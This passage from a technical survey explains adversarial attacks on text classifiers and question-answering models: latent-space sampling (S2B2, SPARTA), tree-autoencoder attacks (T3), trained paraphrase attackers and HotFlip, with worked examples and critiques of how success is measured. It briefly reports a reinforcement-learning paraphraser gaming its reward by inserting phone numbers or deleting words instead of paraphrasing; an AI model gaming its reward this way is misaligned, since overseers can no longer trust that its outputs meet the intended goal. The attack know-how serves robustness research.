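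The simpler of the paper's two search methods looks gradually farther from the starting vector. It draws 100 random vectors within 0.01 of that vector, decodes them and checks whether the victim model's label changes for any of them. If none change, it draws 100 more at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. It stops at the first range where a label changes and keeps the nearest vector that changed it. Finding an adversarial example at a distance of 0.26 would take $26 \times 100 = 2{,}600$ queries.

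The other method starts with a wide range of distances and shrinks it. Whenever a sample changes the label, its distance becomes the new outer limit. If none does, the attack samples the outer half of the range more densely. It finishes by moving inward in small steps until several in a row find no adversarial example. Zhao and colleagues found this method about four times faster than the first, with similar results. Both methods sample at random, so they may miss an adversarial example closer than the one they return.

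The shrinking search was used on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The attack changed only the hypothesis. The table gives results for 1,260 test sentences and three victim models. For each model, the last column gives the share of sentences for which its adversarial example was further from the original than the other two models' examples.

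| Victim model | Accuracy | Average latent distance | Furthest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | 62.0% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM, which also uses the sentence's grammatical structure | 89.0% | 0.26 | 66% |

The attack had to move further against more accurate models. Zhao and colleagues conclude that latent distance could rank models by robustness without labelled data. But they acknowledge that moving further is also more likely to change the correct answer. In one example, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees" and the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods", which may or may not be true given the premise. The attack on the TreeLSTM changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", and the model switched its answer to contradiction, which many people would agree with.

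A small human study also supports this. It used 20 premise–hypothesis pairs and collected four responses to each question. Participants judged 86% of the sentences that fooled the LSTM to be grammatical and 81% to be similar to the original. For the TreeLSTM, the figures were 78% and 58%. Participants did not judge whether the correct answer had changed.

The method suits some tests in which the meaning need not stay the same. Zhao and colleagues searched for English sentences with two verbs that Google Translate, in October 2017, translated into German with only one. They started with "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating" and reached "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation left out "eating". The new sentence describes a different scene, but this does not undermine the finding, because the translation is wrong for the new sentence.

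### Steering by class probabilities

Zhao and colleagues' search uses no information from a failed sample beyond the fact that it failed. Moraffah and Liu's S2B2 instead uses the class probabilities to decide where to sample next. It encodes and decodes sentences with OPTIMUS, a variational autoencoder whose encoder is BERT and whose decoder is GPT-2. Moraffah and Liu trained OPTIMUS further on the training set of each dataset they attacked, so their attacker needs a collection of similar texts.

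S2B2 draws each movement from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, which they fix at 1. The attack looks for the mean that gives the lowest average loss. For a decoded text $x'$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}'(x') = \max\left(0,\; \log F_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} \log F_k(x')\right) + \lambda \, D(x, x')$$

Here $F_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$, $y$ is the correct class, and $D$ is one minus the BERTScore between the two texts. The attacker cannot compute how the loss changes with $\mu$, because that would require the victim's gradients. Natural evolution strategies, the search method that S2B2 uses, estimate it from $p$ samples:

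$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathcal{L}'(x'_i)\, \frac{\delta_i - \mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta \hat{g}$$

The following invented example has two samples, a two-dimensional latent space, $\mu$ starting at $(0, 0)$, and $\lambda = 1$. The original text is "Perfect performance by the actor".

| Movement $\delta$ | Decoded text | Probability of "positive" | Margin | $D$ | Loss |
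|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, −0.5) | The actor performed perfectly | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| (−0.5, 1.0) | The actor gave a performance without a flaw | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.6 |

The estimated gradient is

$$\hat{g} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[3.0 \times (1.0, -0.5) + 0.6 \times (-0.5, 1.0)\right] = (1.35, -0.45)$$

With Moraffah and Liu's learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, the new mean is $(-0.0135, 0.0045)$. Each sample pushes the mean away from itself, but the first pushes five times as hard because its loss is five times as large. The mean therefore moves towards the second sample, which came closer to fooling the victim.

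The real attack draws 20 samples in each of 50 rounds, for at most $50 \times 20 = 1{,}000$ queries. The updates may be small compared with the random noise. If all 50 updates were as large as the one above and went in the same direction, the mean would move by 0.68 in the first coordinate, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. In that case, much of the distance between the original vector and a successful one would come from the noise.

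Moraffah and Liu compared S2B2 with five other sentence-level attacks on three victim models and three datasets, and S2B2 had the highest success rate each time. Against BERT, it succeeded on 81.2% of AG News items, 66.9% of Yelp reviews and 62.2% of IMDB reviews. The attack they label "GAN-based", which uses a latent space like Zhao and colleagues' and has access only to the victim's output labels, succeeded on 70.2%, 38.6% and 44.6%, respectively.

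### Learning a distribution around the original

SPARTA, from October 2025, is also a sampling attack, but it targets image-segmentation models that take text queries. Given a photograph and the question "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?", such a model must mark the pixels that show the utensil. The attack rewords the question and leaves the photograph unchanged.

Zinkovich and colleagues encode the query with SONAR to get $z_0$ and then sample vectors from a Gaussian centred there:

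$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu, \operatorname{diag}(\sigma^2)\right), \qquad R = -\mathrm{IoU}(\hat{m}, m)$$

The victim marks an area $\hat{m}$ in response to the decoded query, and $m$ is the correct area. Their intersection over union, or IoU, is the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A perfect answer has an IoU of 1 and gives the attacker a reward $R$ of −1. An answer that misses the object entirely gives a reward of 0.

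Reinforcement learning then adjusts the Gaussian so that samples with high rewards become more likely. In S2B2, every sample with a positive loss pushes the mean away. SPARTA instead subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, so samples that do better than expected pull the mean towards them and the rest push it away. It also learns a separate spread for each coordinate. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, removes the incentive to make any sample more than 20% more or less likely in one update. The listed settings, 32 samples in each of 100 iterations, imply 3,200 queries to the victim per text.

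To preserve the meaning, SPARTA adds a penalty on the distance that the mean has moved:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \lambda_{\text{sim}} \lVert \mu - z_0 \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda_{\text{sim}} = 50{,}000$$

A movement of length 0.01 incurs a penalty of 5. S2B2's penalty compares the decoded text with the original, so it detects at least some drift wherever it arises. SPARTA's penalty uses only vectors, so it cannot detect when the decoder renders a faithful vector badly. Zinkovich and colleagues check the decoded queries after the attack finishes.

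### One step along the gradient

An attacker who has the victim's parameters can do without sampling. Sooksatra and colleagues apply the Fast Gradient Sign Method to the latent vector as if it were an image:

$$z^* = z + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_z L\left(F(D(z)), y\right)\right), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.05$$

They call this the first white-box attack on a text's latent representation, although T3 had already followed gradients back through a decoder in 2019. They also do not explain how the gradient passes through the decoder's choice of words, which is discrete and so has no useful gradient.

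The attack changed the labels an LSTM classifier gave to 15% of world news and 33% of science and technology news. The classifier was 90% accurate on AG News. Sooksatra and colleagues count a success only if the classifier gives the original text and its reconstruction from the unmoved vector the same label. This excludes label changes caused by reconstruction error, but not cases where moving the vector changes the text's actual topic. Some topics are also closely related. In one successful attack, the label of a story about Google's shares changed from business to science and technology.

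### How much of the success is drift?

Moraffah and Liu's comparison of different kinds of guidance is the best test of what the search contributes. In that comparison, unguided decoding already fooled BERT on 69.1% of AG News items. The table gives success rates in per cent for AG News and IMDB, and also includes Zhao and colleagues' type of encoder and decoder as a source of candidates.

| Dataset and source of candidates | No feedback | Labels only | Probabilities used to choose | Probabilities used to steer |
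|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, variational autoencoder | 69.1 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| AG News, Zhao and colleagues' type of codec | 62.9 | 70.2 | 73.1 | – |
| AG News, paraphrase generator | 63.4 | 68.1 | 75.2 | – |
| IMDB, variational autoencoder | 40.1 | 45.9 | 52.3 | 62.2 |
| IMDB, Zhao and colleagues' type of codec | 38.9 | 44.6 | 57.4 | – |
| IMDB, paraphrase generator | 38.2 | 42.9 | 54.7 | – |

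The search adds 12 percentage points on AG News and 22 on IMDB, so it matters more for the longer texts. The unguided attack still reaches about 85% of the full rate on AG News and 64% on IMDB. The variational autoencoder is not always the best source of candidates. Both alternatives did better on IMDB when the attack used probabilities only to choose among finished texts.

The unguided rates may be high because BERT is so fragile that almost any rewording confuses it, or because the decoder often writes a text whose correct label is different. These explanations are hard to tell apart, as a rough calculation shows. AG News has four equally common topics, so if a decoder ignored its input and wrote about a random topic, even a perfect classifier would give a new label in 75% of cases, and the attack would count every one as a success. On reviews that are half positive and half negative, the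 figure would be 50%. The observed rates are slightly lower, at 69.1% for AG News and 40.1% for the reviews.

This does not prove that drift caused the successes. The unguided texts had average similarity scores of 0.66 on AG News and 0.50 on IMDB, so the decoder's output still depended on its input. But we can't tell from the success rates alone whether the classifier was fooled or correctly labeled a text whose meaning had changed. Moraffah and Liu could have separated the two cases by decoding the unmoved vectors to count how many labels changed, and by asking people to label the decoded texts, but they report neither test.

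They rely instead on the similarity score, which for the full attack on BERT averages 0.72 on AG News, 0.71 on Yelp and 0.65 on IMDB. The score does show that S2B2's texts stay closer to the originals than those of the paraphrase-based attacks, which score between 0.51 and 0.58 on AG News. The penalty $\lambda$ also works as intended, since raising it makes the texts more similar to the originals and the attack less successful.

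The score does not measure whether the correct label stayed the same. An average of 0.72 could come from a mixture of near-copies and unrelated stories, and a review can keep nearly all its words while reversing its verdict. Other researchers set stricter limits for individual texts. The chained word attacks in *OASIS*, for instance, had to reach 0.9, although scores from different encoders are not strictly comparable. The examples that Moraffah and Liu print keep their labels. One review calling a shop "very small, yet nice" becomes "this store is small but enjoyable", and BERT's classification changes to negative. A few chosen examples are not enough to tell how common such cases are.

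To test their checks against human judgement, Zinkovich and colleagues collected 310 pairs of original and altered queries from SPARTA and the attacks they compared it with, and marked by hand which were valid paraphrases. Their best automatic filter combined a rating from the language model Qwen3-32B, a minimum embedding similarity of 0.825 and a check that capital letters and final punctuation had not changed. Of the pairs it accepted, 67% were valid according to the human annotations, compared with 53% for the rating alone. About a third of the queries that pass the filter may not mean the same as the original. They say that no attack they tested guarantees a valid paraphrase, and that some of SPARTA's paraphrases would seem unnatural to a human reader.

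### Generators that need no search for each text

An attacker can also have a model rewrite the sentence directly, without searching a latent space for each input. SCPN (Iyyer et al., 2018) paraphrases a sentence to fit a given grammatical template. MAYA, from 2021, generates paraphrases and tests them on the victim model. In Moraffah and Liu's comparison on AG News, SCPN fooled BERT on 63.4% of inputs without any feedback. MAYA reached 71.3% using labels, and 75.2% when Moraffah and Liu extended it to pick the candidate with the lowest probability for the correct class. They attribute the paraphrases' low similarity scores to the templates, which can, for example, turn a statement into a question.

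Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, also removed the need for an original text. As the generator, they trained a variational autoencoder whose decoder takes a random vector and a chosen sentiment. The decoder is meant to write a review that a human would label with that sentiment but the victim model would not. During training, the generator receives gradients from the victim model, a convolutional network. After training, it can produce any number of reviews in 0.014 seconds each, without querying the victim model again.

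Before this adversarial training, the victim model misclassified 10.3% of the film reviews generated by the Rotten Tomatoes model and 20.1% of those by the IMDB model. These rates are far below the 69.1% for unguided decoding in S2B2, but they are not directly comparable because Ren and colleagues used a different victim model, only two classes, and a decoder that received the intended sentiment as an input.

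The generator trains to fool both the victim model and the discriminators, networks that learn to tell generated reviews from real ones of the same sentiment. In their most informative experiment, Ren and colleagues removed the discriminators and compared the results, judging the validity of 100 generated texts by hand.

| Dataset | Discriminators | Success rate | Valid according to human judgement |
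|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | No | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | Yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | No | 94.3% | 12% |

Without discriminators, the generator could easily make the victim call a supposedly positive review negative by including words such as "bad". This raised the success rate slightly but made most of the successes worthless, so the success rate alone would have made the worse attack look better.

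Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, started from a paraphraser that already worked, built on the language model T5, and used reinforcement learning to turn it into an attacker. The reward for rewriting $x$ as $x'$ is

$$r(x, x') = \max\left(0, \min\left(\alpha,\; \eta \, c(x, x') \left[f_y(x) - f_y(x')\right]\right)\right)$$

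The bracketed term is the fall in the victim's probability for the correct class, which $\eta$ scales and $\alpha$ caps. The factor $c$ is 1 if the new text meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, so an invalid text gets no reward. The constraints include a similarity of at least 0.8 between the original and new texts, and a separate model must estimate less than a 0.2 probability that they contradict each other. A further penalty keeps the trained model close to the original paraphraser.

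The model repeatedly earned the reward without paraphrasing. In a film review with the phrase "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye", it deleted "fails to", added telephone numbers, or wrote "fails to fail to hit". Roth and colleagues limited changes in length and banned opening or closing phrases such as "nonetheless", which softened the verdict. They accepted that some bad texts would still pass.

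The finished attack generates 48 paraphrases of each input and succeeds if at least one meets the constraints and fools the victim model. In the results table, training raised the success rate from 14.5% to 85.5% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 11.3% to 88.1% on a dataset of financial news. The paper's text gives lower top rates of 61.9% and 82.0% without explaining the difference. The table's figures come from the best of three training runs, which varied considerably.

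Under the same constraints, the strongest word-level attack succeeded on 93.9% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 91.2% of financial texts, but it needed an average of 976 queries per review and 1,331 per financial text. The trained paraphraser needs 48 per text, excluding the queries made during training, so the number of queries it saves overall depends on how many texts the attacker wants to alter.

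Roth and colleagues also had people check a small sample of successful attacks on the financial texts to see whether the correct label still applied. It did for 59% of the trained model's examples and 50% of the word-level attack's. It also applied to all of the original paraphraser's examples in the sample, but that paraphraser had fooled the classifier on only about one text in nine.

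## How does AdvCodec, later called T3, build an adversarial sentence?

The latent-space attacks in the previous section rewrite a whole text, which may change its meaning. AdvCodec instead adds one sentence and leaves the original text unchanged. The attacker encodes an ordinary sentence, then uses the victim model's gradients, passed back through the decoder, to adjust the encoding until the decoded sentence makes the victim give a chosen wrong output.

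Wang and colleagues released the method in 2019 and published it as T3 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2020. The first version also described a "scatter" attack, which inserts single words at several points in a text, but the published paper focuses on the attack that adds a sentence. The paper's subtitle begins "Tree-Autoencoder Regularized" in the PDF and "Tree-Autoencoder Constrained" in the conference's online record. Either word fits, because the codec makes the new sentence follow the grammatical structure of the old one.

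### A codec shaped like a dependency tree

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. The main verb usually depends on nothing else, so it hangs from an artificial node called the root. For the question about *Doctor Who*, "Who ended the series in 1989?", T3 starts from the false statement "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989", which has this tree:

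| Word | Depends on | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| ended | root | main verb |
| Trump | ended | subject |
| series | ended | object |
| 1989 | ended | time |
| Donald | Trump | part of a name |
| the | series | article |
| in | 1989 | preposition |

The encoder is a Child-Sum Tree-LSTM, a version of the LSTM that reads a tree instead of a sequence. It begins with the words that have no dependents and works up to the root. At each word $j$, it adds up the states of the words that depend on $j$ and feeds the sum through the network:

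$$h_j = \text{TreeLSTM}\left(w_j,\; \sum_{k \in C(j)} [h_k; d_{jk}]\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is the state of word $j$, $w_j$ is its embedding, and $C(j)$ is the set of words that depend on it. The vector $d_{jk}$ represents the grammatical relation, such as subject or object, and the semicolon joins the two vectors end to end. In the example, the encoder computes the states of "Donald", "the" and "in" first, then those of "Trump", "series" and "1989", then "ended", and finally the root. The root's state is a vector of 300 numbers that must summarise the whole sentence.

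Wang and colleagues found no existing decoder that could reverse this process, so they designed one. It starts at the root and works down the same tree, one level at a time. To write word $j$, it uses the state of the parent $i$, the embedding of the word it has already written there, and the relation between the two:

$$h_j = \text{LSTM}\left([h_i; w_i; d_{ij}]\right), \qquad y_j = \text{one-hot}\left(\arg\max(W h_j + b)\right)$$

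The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ turn the state into one logit for every word in the codec's vocabulary. The argmax picks the word with the highest logit, and "one-hot" means that the output is a list of zeros with a single 1 at that word's position. Training adjusts the encoder $E$ and the decoder $D$ to minimise the reconstruction loss

$$-\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log p_D\left(x \mid s, E(x, s)\right)\right]$$

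where $s$ is the dependency tree of sentence $x$. The loss is low when the decoder gives the original words a high probability.

The encoder and decoder both receive the tree, so the vector doesn't have to store the sentence's length or structure. The decoder fills each position in the tree with one word. T3 can therefore turn "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" into "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", but not into "The series ended in 1989 because of Donald Trump". By contrast, the sampling attacks in the previous section can reorder or shorten a sentence.

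The tree also does not guarantee good grammar. It determines which word depends on which, but the decoder can still choose words that don't fit together, such as "on 1988" or, in a sentence produced for another question, "serving a private businesses".

### Choosing a seed and encoding it

The attacker chooses a starting sentence, called the seed, encodes it as one or more vectors, searches for a useful change to them, and decodes the result.

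To attack a sentiment classifier, AdvCodec can use any sentence from the review as the seed. It puts an altered copy of that sentence at the beginning of the review and leaves the original in place. To attack a question-answering model, it turns the question into a statement with a false answer, alters that statement, and adds it after the passage.

The two versions of T3 change different vectors after encoding the seed. T3(SENT) changes only the root vector, $z = h_{\text{root}}$, while T3(WORD) changes the vectors of all $n$ words, $z = [h_1, h_2, \dots, h_n]$. Wang and colleagues call these the leaf vectors, although strictly only words without dependents are leaves in a dependency tree. For the seven-word sentence "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989", T3(SENT) can adjust 300 numbers and T3(WORD) can adjust $7 \times 300 = 2{,}100$.

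T3(WORD) can therefore change one word while leaving the others almost untouched. The first version of the paper makes this explicit with a mask:

$$z'_i = z_i + m_i \delta_i$$

The movement of word $i$ is $\delta_i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the attacker wants to change the word and 0 otherwise. The scatter attack used the same formula to optimise only the words it had inserted.

T3(SENT) has no separate control for each word, because the decoder computes every word from the same root vector. To replace only "series", the search must find a change to this vector that alters the highest-scoring word at that position and no other. Changing a word can also affect the words below it in the tree, because the decoder uses each word to choose the words that depend on it. For example, changing "ended" to "ends" can affect the choice of "series", which can then affect the choice of "the".

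Some of the published examples show the difference:

| Version | Seed | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| T3(SENT) | Donald Trump ended the series in 1989 | Donald Trump ends a program on 1988 |
| T3(SENT) | I kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around | I kept expecting to see chickens and chickens walking around |
| T3(WORD) | I had an emergency situation | I had an appalled situation |
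| T3(WORD) | It's quite busy and not very big but people don't normally stay long | It's quite busy and thieves very big but people don't normally stay accusing |

In the first example, T3(SENT) changed five of the seven words, and each new word could plausibly fill the same position. In the second, it changed only one word, so moving the root vector does not always change much of the sentence. That one word still changed the classifier's prediction for an angry review from the most negative rating to the most positive. T3(WORD) replaced "not" with the noun "thieves", making the sentence ungrammatical. There are too few examples to tell how often either version does this.

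Wang and colleagues do not fully explain how T3(WORD) decodes its vectors. In their formula, the decoder computes each word from its parent's state, with no term for a vector that the attacker has changed at the word itself. The instructions for their code include training a tree autoencoder before running T3(SENT) but don't mention this step for T3(WORD). The word-level version may therefore depend on the trained codec less than the paper suggests.

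### The objective

The search looks for a short movement $\delta$ that makes the victim model choose the target class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert \delta \rVert_p + c \, f(z + \delta)$$

The first term is the size of the movement, which for $p = 2$ is its ordinary length. The constant $c$ sets how much success matters compared with staying close to the seed. The function $f$ measures how far the attack is from its goal. It is a margin loss modelled on one that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016:

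$$f(z') = \max\left(\max_{k \neq t} \phi_h(u)_k - \phi_h(u)_t,\; -\kappa\right), \qquad u = [D(z', s); x]$$

The input $u$ to the victim model $h$ is the decoded sentence followed by the original text $x$. The function compares the target's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. This is the targeted version of the margin loss in the first section.

Suppose the attacker wants a five-star review to receive one star. With the unaltered seed, the highest logit among the other ratings is 3.0 and the logit for one star is 1.2, so $f = 3.0 - 1.2 = 1.8$. If $\kappa = 0.5$, $f$ falls as the one-star logit rises relative to the highest other logit, and stops at −0.5 once the one-star logit is at least 0.5 higher. The table shows $f$ and the whole objective for three invented movements, with a small and a large $c$.

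| Length of movement | Best other logit | Target's logit | $f$ | Objective, $c = 0.2$ | Objective, $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.2 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

With $c = 0.2$, the best of the three options is not to move, so the attack fails. With $c = 2$, the longest movement is best. The attacker can't know the right value in advance, so T3 finds both $c$ and $\kappa$ by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidate values.

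Without the lower limit of −0.5 on $f$, the search could keep lowering the objective by raising the target's logit, even after the victim had given the chosen rating. Once $f$ reaches the limit, the search can lower the objective only by shortening the movement, which brings the vector back towards the seed.

Wang and colleagues argue that a gradient search is more efficient than a genetic algorithm, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. That number is just as large for T3, but one gradient calculation estimates how every number in $z$ affects the loss, so the attack can adjust all the words at once. TextFooler's greedy search would have to submit separate texts to get the same information.

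In the reported settings, the search takes up to 100 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, and a learning rate of 0.6. Adam's first update changes each number by about the learning rate, and every number in an LSTM's state lies between −1 and 1. The first step could move the root vector by about $0.6 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 10.4$, which is large given that the vector's greatest possible length is $\sqrt{300} \approx 17.3$. The pseudocode in the first version also stops as soon as the victim model gives the target output, so no later steps can shorten the movement. The attack may therefore return a sentence much further from the seed than necessary, despite the penalty on the movement's length.

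The penalty only keeps the vector near the seed's vector, and it also doesn't measure how the added sentence affects the correct answer. A small change to the vector could still replace a neutral word with one that expresses an opinion, such as "appalled" in the table above. The original review remains intact, but a reader may consider the new word when judging it.

### Getting gradients past the choice of words

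To reduce $f$, the attacker needs to know how a small change in $\delta$ would affect the victim's logits. The argmax in the decoder blocks this calculation. If "emergency" has a logit of 2.0 and "appalled" has 1.8, raising the second to 1.81 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero even though the search is moving in a useful direction. When the logit for "appalled" passes 2.0, the output switches to "appalled", and the gradient does not exist at that point.

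During the search, T3 replaces the argmax with a softmax:

$$y^*_j \sim \text{softmax}\left((W h_j + b)/\tau\right)$$

The output is now a set of weights that add up to one, so the victim model can receive a weighted mixture of word embeddings. A small change in $\delta$ changes this mixture slightly. Wang and colleagues presumably use the weights themselves, although the "∼" in the formula would normally mean that the decoder draws a random word from them. They describe the step as a continuous approximation, and drawing a single word would block the gradient again.

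The temperature $\tau$ determines how evenly the weights are spread. At a high temperature, several words have similar weights, and as $\tau$ falls, the word with the highest logit gets nearly all the weight. T3 lowers the temperature during the search so that the mixture approaches a single word. It then uses the argmax to choose the words of the final sentence.

An invented example shows why the temperature has to fall. The decoder is choosing between "emergency" and "appalled", with the logits given above. The target rating trails by 1.8 if the decoder writes "emergency", as in the earlier example, and leads by 3.0 if it writes "appalled". For simplicity, the example assumes that the lead varies in proportion to the weights, which would not be exactly true of a real model.

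| Temperature | Weight of "emergency" | Weight of "appalled" | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −1.23 |
| Argmax | 1 | 0 | −1.80 |

At $\tau = 1$, the mixture fools the victim model. But an attacker can't submit a mixture of two words as text, and the argmax returns "emergency", which doesn't fool the model. A search at this temperature could therefore stop at a vector whose decoded sentence fails. At $\tau = 0.1$, the target's lead is already negative, so the loss keeps pushing the vector until "appalled" has the higher logit.

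Starting at a low temperature would cause a different problem. If the two logits were 2.0 apart instead of 0.2, a small rise in the logit for "appalled" would increase the word's weight at a rate of about 0.1 when $\tau = 1$, but only about 0.00000002 when $\tau = 0.1$, which would leave the search almost no gradient to follow.

Even with a falling temperature, the final sentence can behave differently from the mixture. The search computed its gradients by feeding the victim model only mixtures. The decoder also used mixtures to choose the words lower in the tree, so when a parent becomes a single word, the words that depend on it may change too. A larger $\kappa$ can help the attack survive these changes, because the target class must outscore the others by a wider margin on the mixture before the search stops trying to increase that margin.

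Later gradient attacks also had to map continuous variables back to words. *TextGrad* (2022) does this by sampling, whereas T3 takes the single highest-scoring word at each position. *TextGrad* also optimises the choice of positions to change jointly with the changes themselves.

The attack succeeds only if the final words, rather than the mixture, make the victim give the target output. For question answering, Wang and colleagues also required the added sentence to share no words with the sentence that contains the correct answer, to keep it from contradicting the passage. If the attack doesn't meet this condition within the maximum number of steps, it counts as a failure.

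AdvCodec can't have applied this rule to every word, since "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988" and the sentence about Jonathan Powell both contain "a". Two sentences can also contradict each other without sharing any words. For example, "Donald Trump cancelled Doctor Who" would contradict "Jonathan Powell ended the series". The rule needs an answer sentence, so it doesn't apply to sentiment classification, and the paper describes no equivalent check for reviews.

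### Does the tree help?

To test the codec, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a sequence autoencoder, which reads and writes sentences from left to right. They attacked BiDAF, a question-answering model from 2016, and tried to make it choose an answer at a given position in the added sentence. The table shows how well BiDAF's answers matched the correct ones, so lower scores mean a stronger attack. It also includes AddSent, a 2017 attack by Jia and Liang that adds a manually constructed distracting sentence and uses no codec.

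| Added sentence | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 70.6 |
| Sequence autoencoder | 51.3 | 57.5 |
| T3(SENT) | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| T3(WORD) | 15.0 | 17.6 |
| AddSent | 25.3 | 32.0 |

The sequence autoencoder lowered EM by 8.7 points, while T3(SENT) lowered it by 30.7 and T3(WORD) by 45.0. With 1,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so chance does not explain the differences.

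The tree may not be what makes the attack stronger, because the two codecs differ in other ways too. In the sequence version, the attack changed only the encoder's final state. The decoder also used attention, which let it draw on the encoder's state at every word, and the attack left the earlier states unchanged. The decoder could therefore have kept reproducing the seed however far the final state moved. In T3(SENT), the root vector is the decoder's only source of information about the seed's words.

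The sequence autoencoder may also have reproduced text less accurately than the tree autoencoder, whose decoder has less to predict because it receives the correct grammatical structure along with the vector. Errors in reproducing the seed would weaken the attack for reasons unrelated to the search. They might remove words shared with the question, which help attract the victim model's attention to the added sentence.

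The gap between T3(SENT) and T3(WORD) probably has more to do with T3(WORD)'s ability to adjust every word separately than with the codec. A sequence autoencoder that let the attack move the vectors of all its words would have been a better comparison for T3(WORD). Adding the seed without moving any vectors would also have been a useful control. AddSent lowered BiDAF's accuracy more than T3(SENT) did, so a well-chosen distracting sentence can do a great deal of damage without any gradient search. However, AddSent can't aim for a particular wrong answer, and the scores in the table don't show how often T3 got the model to give the answer it targeted.

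Later attacks also succeeded without trees. S2B2, from the previous section, used a variational autoencoder that encodes and decodes ordinary sequences. Its success rates are not comparable with T3's, because it attacked a different task and rewrote the original text, but they make it unlikely that a codec attack needs a parse tree to work. The tree does provide a way to keep the new sentence close to the seed's structure.

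### The cost of the parser and the codec

The tree makes the attack harder to set up. Wang and colleagues first used Stanford University's CoreNLP parser to find the structure of every sentence in their training set of 500,000 Yelp reviews. They then trained the codec for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. They offer the trained codec for download, but an attacker still has to parse each new seed. If the parser makes a mistake, the encoder and decoder both use the wrong tree.

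The training data also limits what the codec can write, because the decoder can choose only words from its own vocabulary, which comes from reviews of restaurants and shops. Wang and colleagues used the same codec to attack question answering, where the passages come from Wikipedia and contain many names and technical terms. They can keep the attacker's chosen answer, such as "Donald Trump", by copying it unchanged from the seed, even if the decoder would not have written it, but the decoder can still change the rest of the sentence. The codec's average reconstruction loss on its test set was 0.63. If this is an average per word in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct word was about $e^{-0.63} = 53\%$. This figure was measured on reviews, so it doesn't show how well the codec reproduces statements built from questions about Wikipedia articles.

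## How do gradient-based text attacks work, and how do codec attacks compare with them?

T3 uses gradients to move a latent vector and relies on a parser and a trained codec to turn that vector into a sentence. An attacker who has the victim's parameters can instead apply the gradient directly to the words, without a parser or codec. This is difficult because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while any change to a text alters at least one whole character. The same problem arises in T3 at the decoder's argmax.

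### HotFlip: estimating every swap at once

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, kept the text discrete and used the gradient only to predict which swap would raise the victim's loss $L$ the most. They represent each character or word as a one-hot vector, with its single 1 at that item's place in the vocabulary. Replacing word $a$ at position $i$ with word $b$ moves the 1 to another place, and the gradient gives a first-order estimate of the effect:

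$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$$

Here $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for word $b$ in the one-hot vector at position $i$, $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the two words, and $\nabla_{e_i} L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The second form holds because the victim uses the one-hot vector only to look up an embedding.

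Suppose a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings gives "Perfect performance by the actor" a 0.90 probability of being positive, so the loss is $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.105$. Suppose also that the embedding of "Perfect" is (2.0, 1.0) and the loss gradient at its position is (−0.3, 0.2).

| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "Perfect" | Estimated change in loss | Implied probability of "positive" | Cosine similarity to "Perfect" |
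|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb | (2.2, 0.8) | (0.2, −0.2) | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flawless | (1.6, 1.4) | (−0.4, 0.4) | +0.20 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Spotless | (0.5, 2.0) | (−1.5, 1.0) | +0.65 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Awful | (−2.0, 0.5) | (−4.0, −0.5) | +1.10 | 0.30 | −0.76 |

For "Spotless", the estimate is $(-1.5)(-0.3) + (1.0)(0.2) = 0.65$. Without constraints, the attacker would choose "Awful", which reverses the review's meaning, so the victim's changed label would be correct. To prevent such swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word and the same part of speech, and they did not replace stop words. The similarity requirement excludes both "Awful" and "Spotless", and neither of the remaining words changes the label.

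The estimate extends a straight line from the current word's embedding, so it is most reliable for words with nearby embeddings. "Awful" is so far from "Perfect" that the slope of the loss may be quite different there. But the method needs little compute, because one forward and one backward pass through the model give an estimate for every word at every position. For five words and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is about 150,000 swaps.

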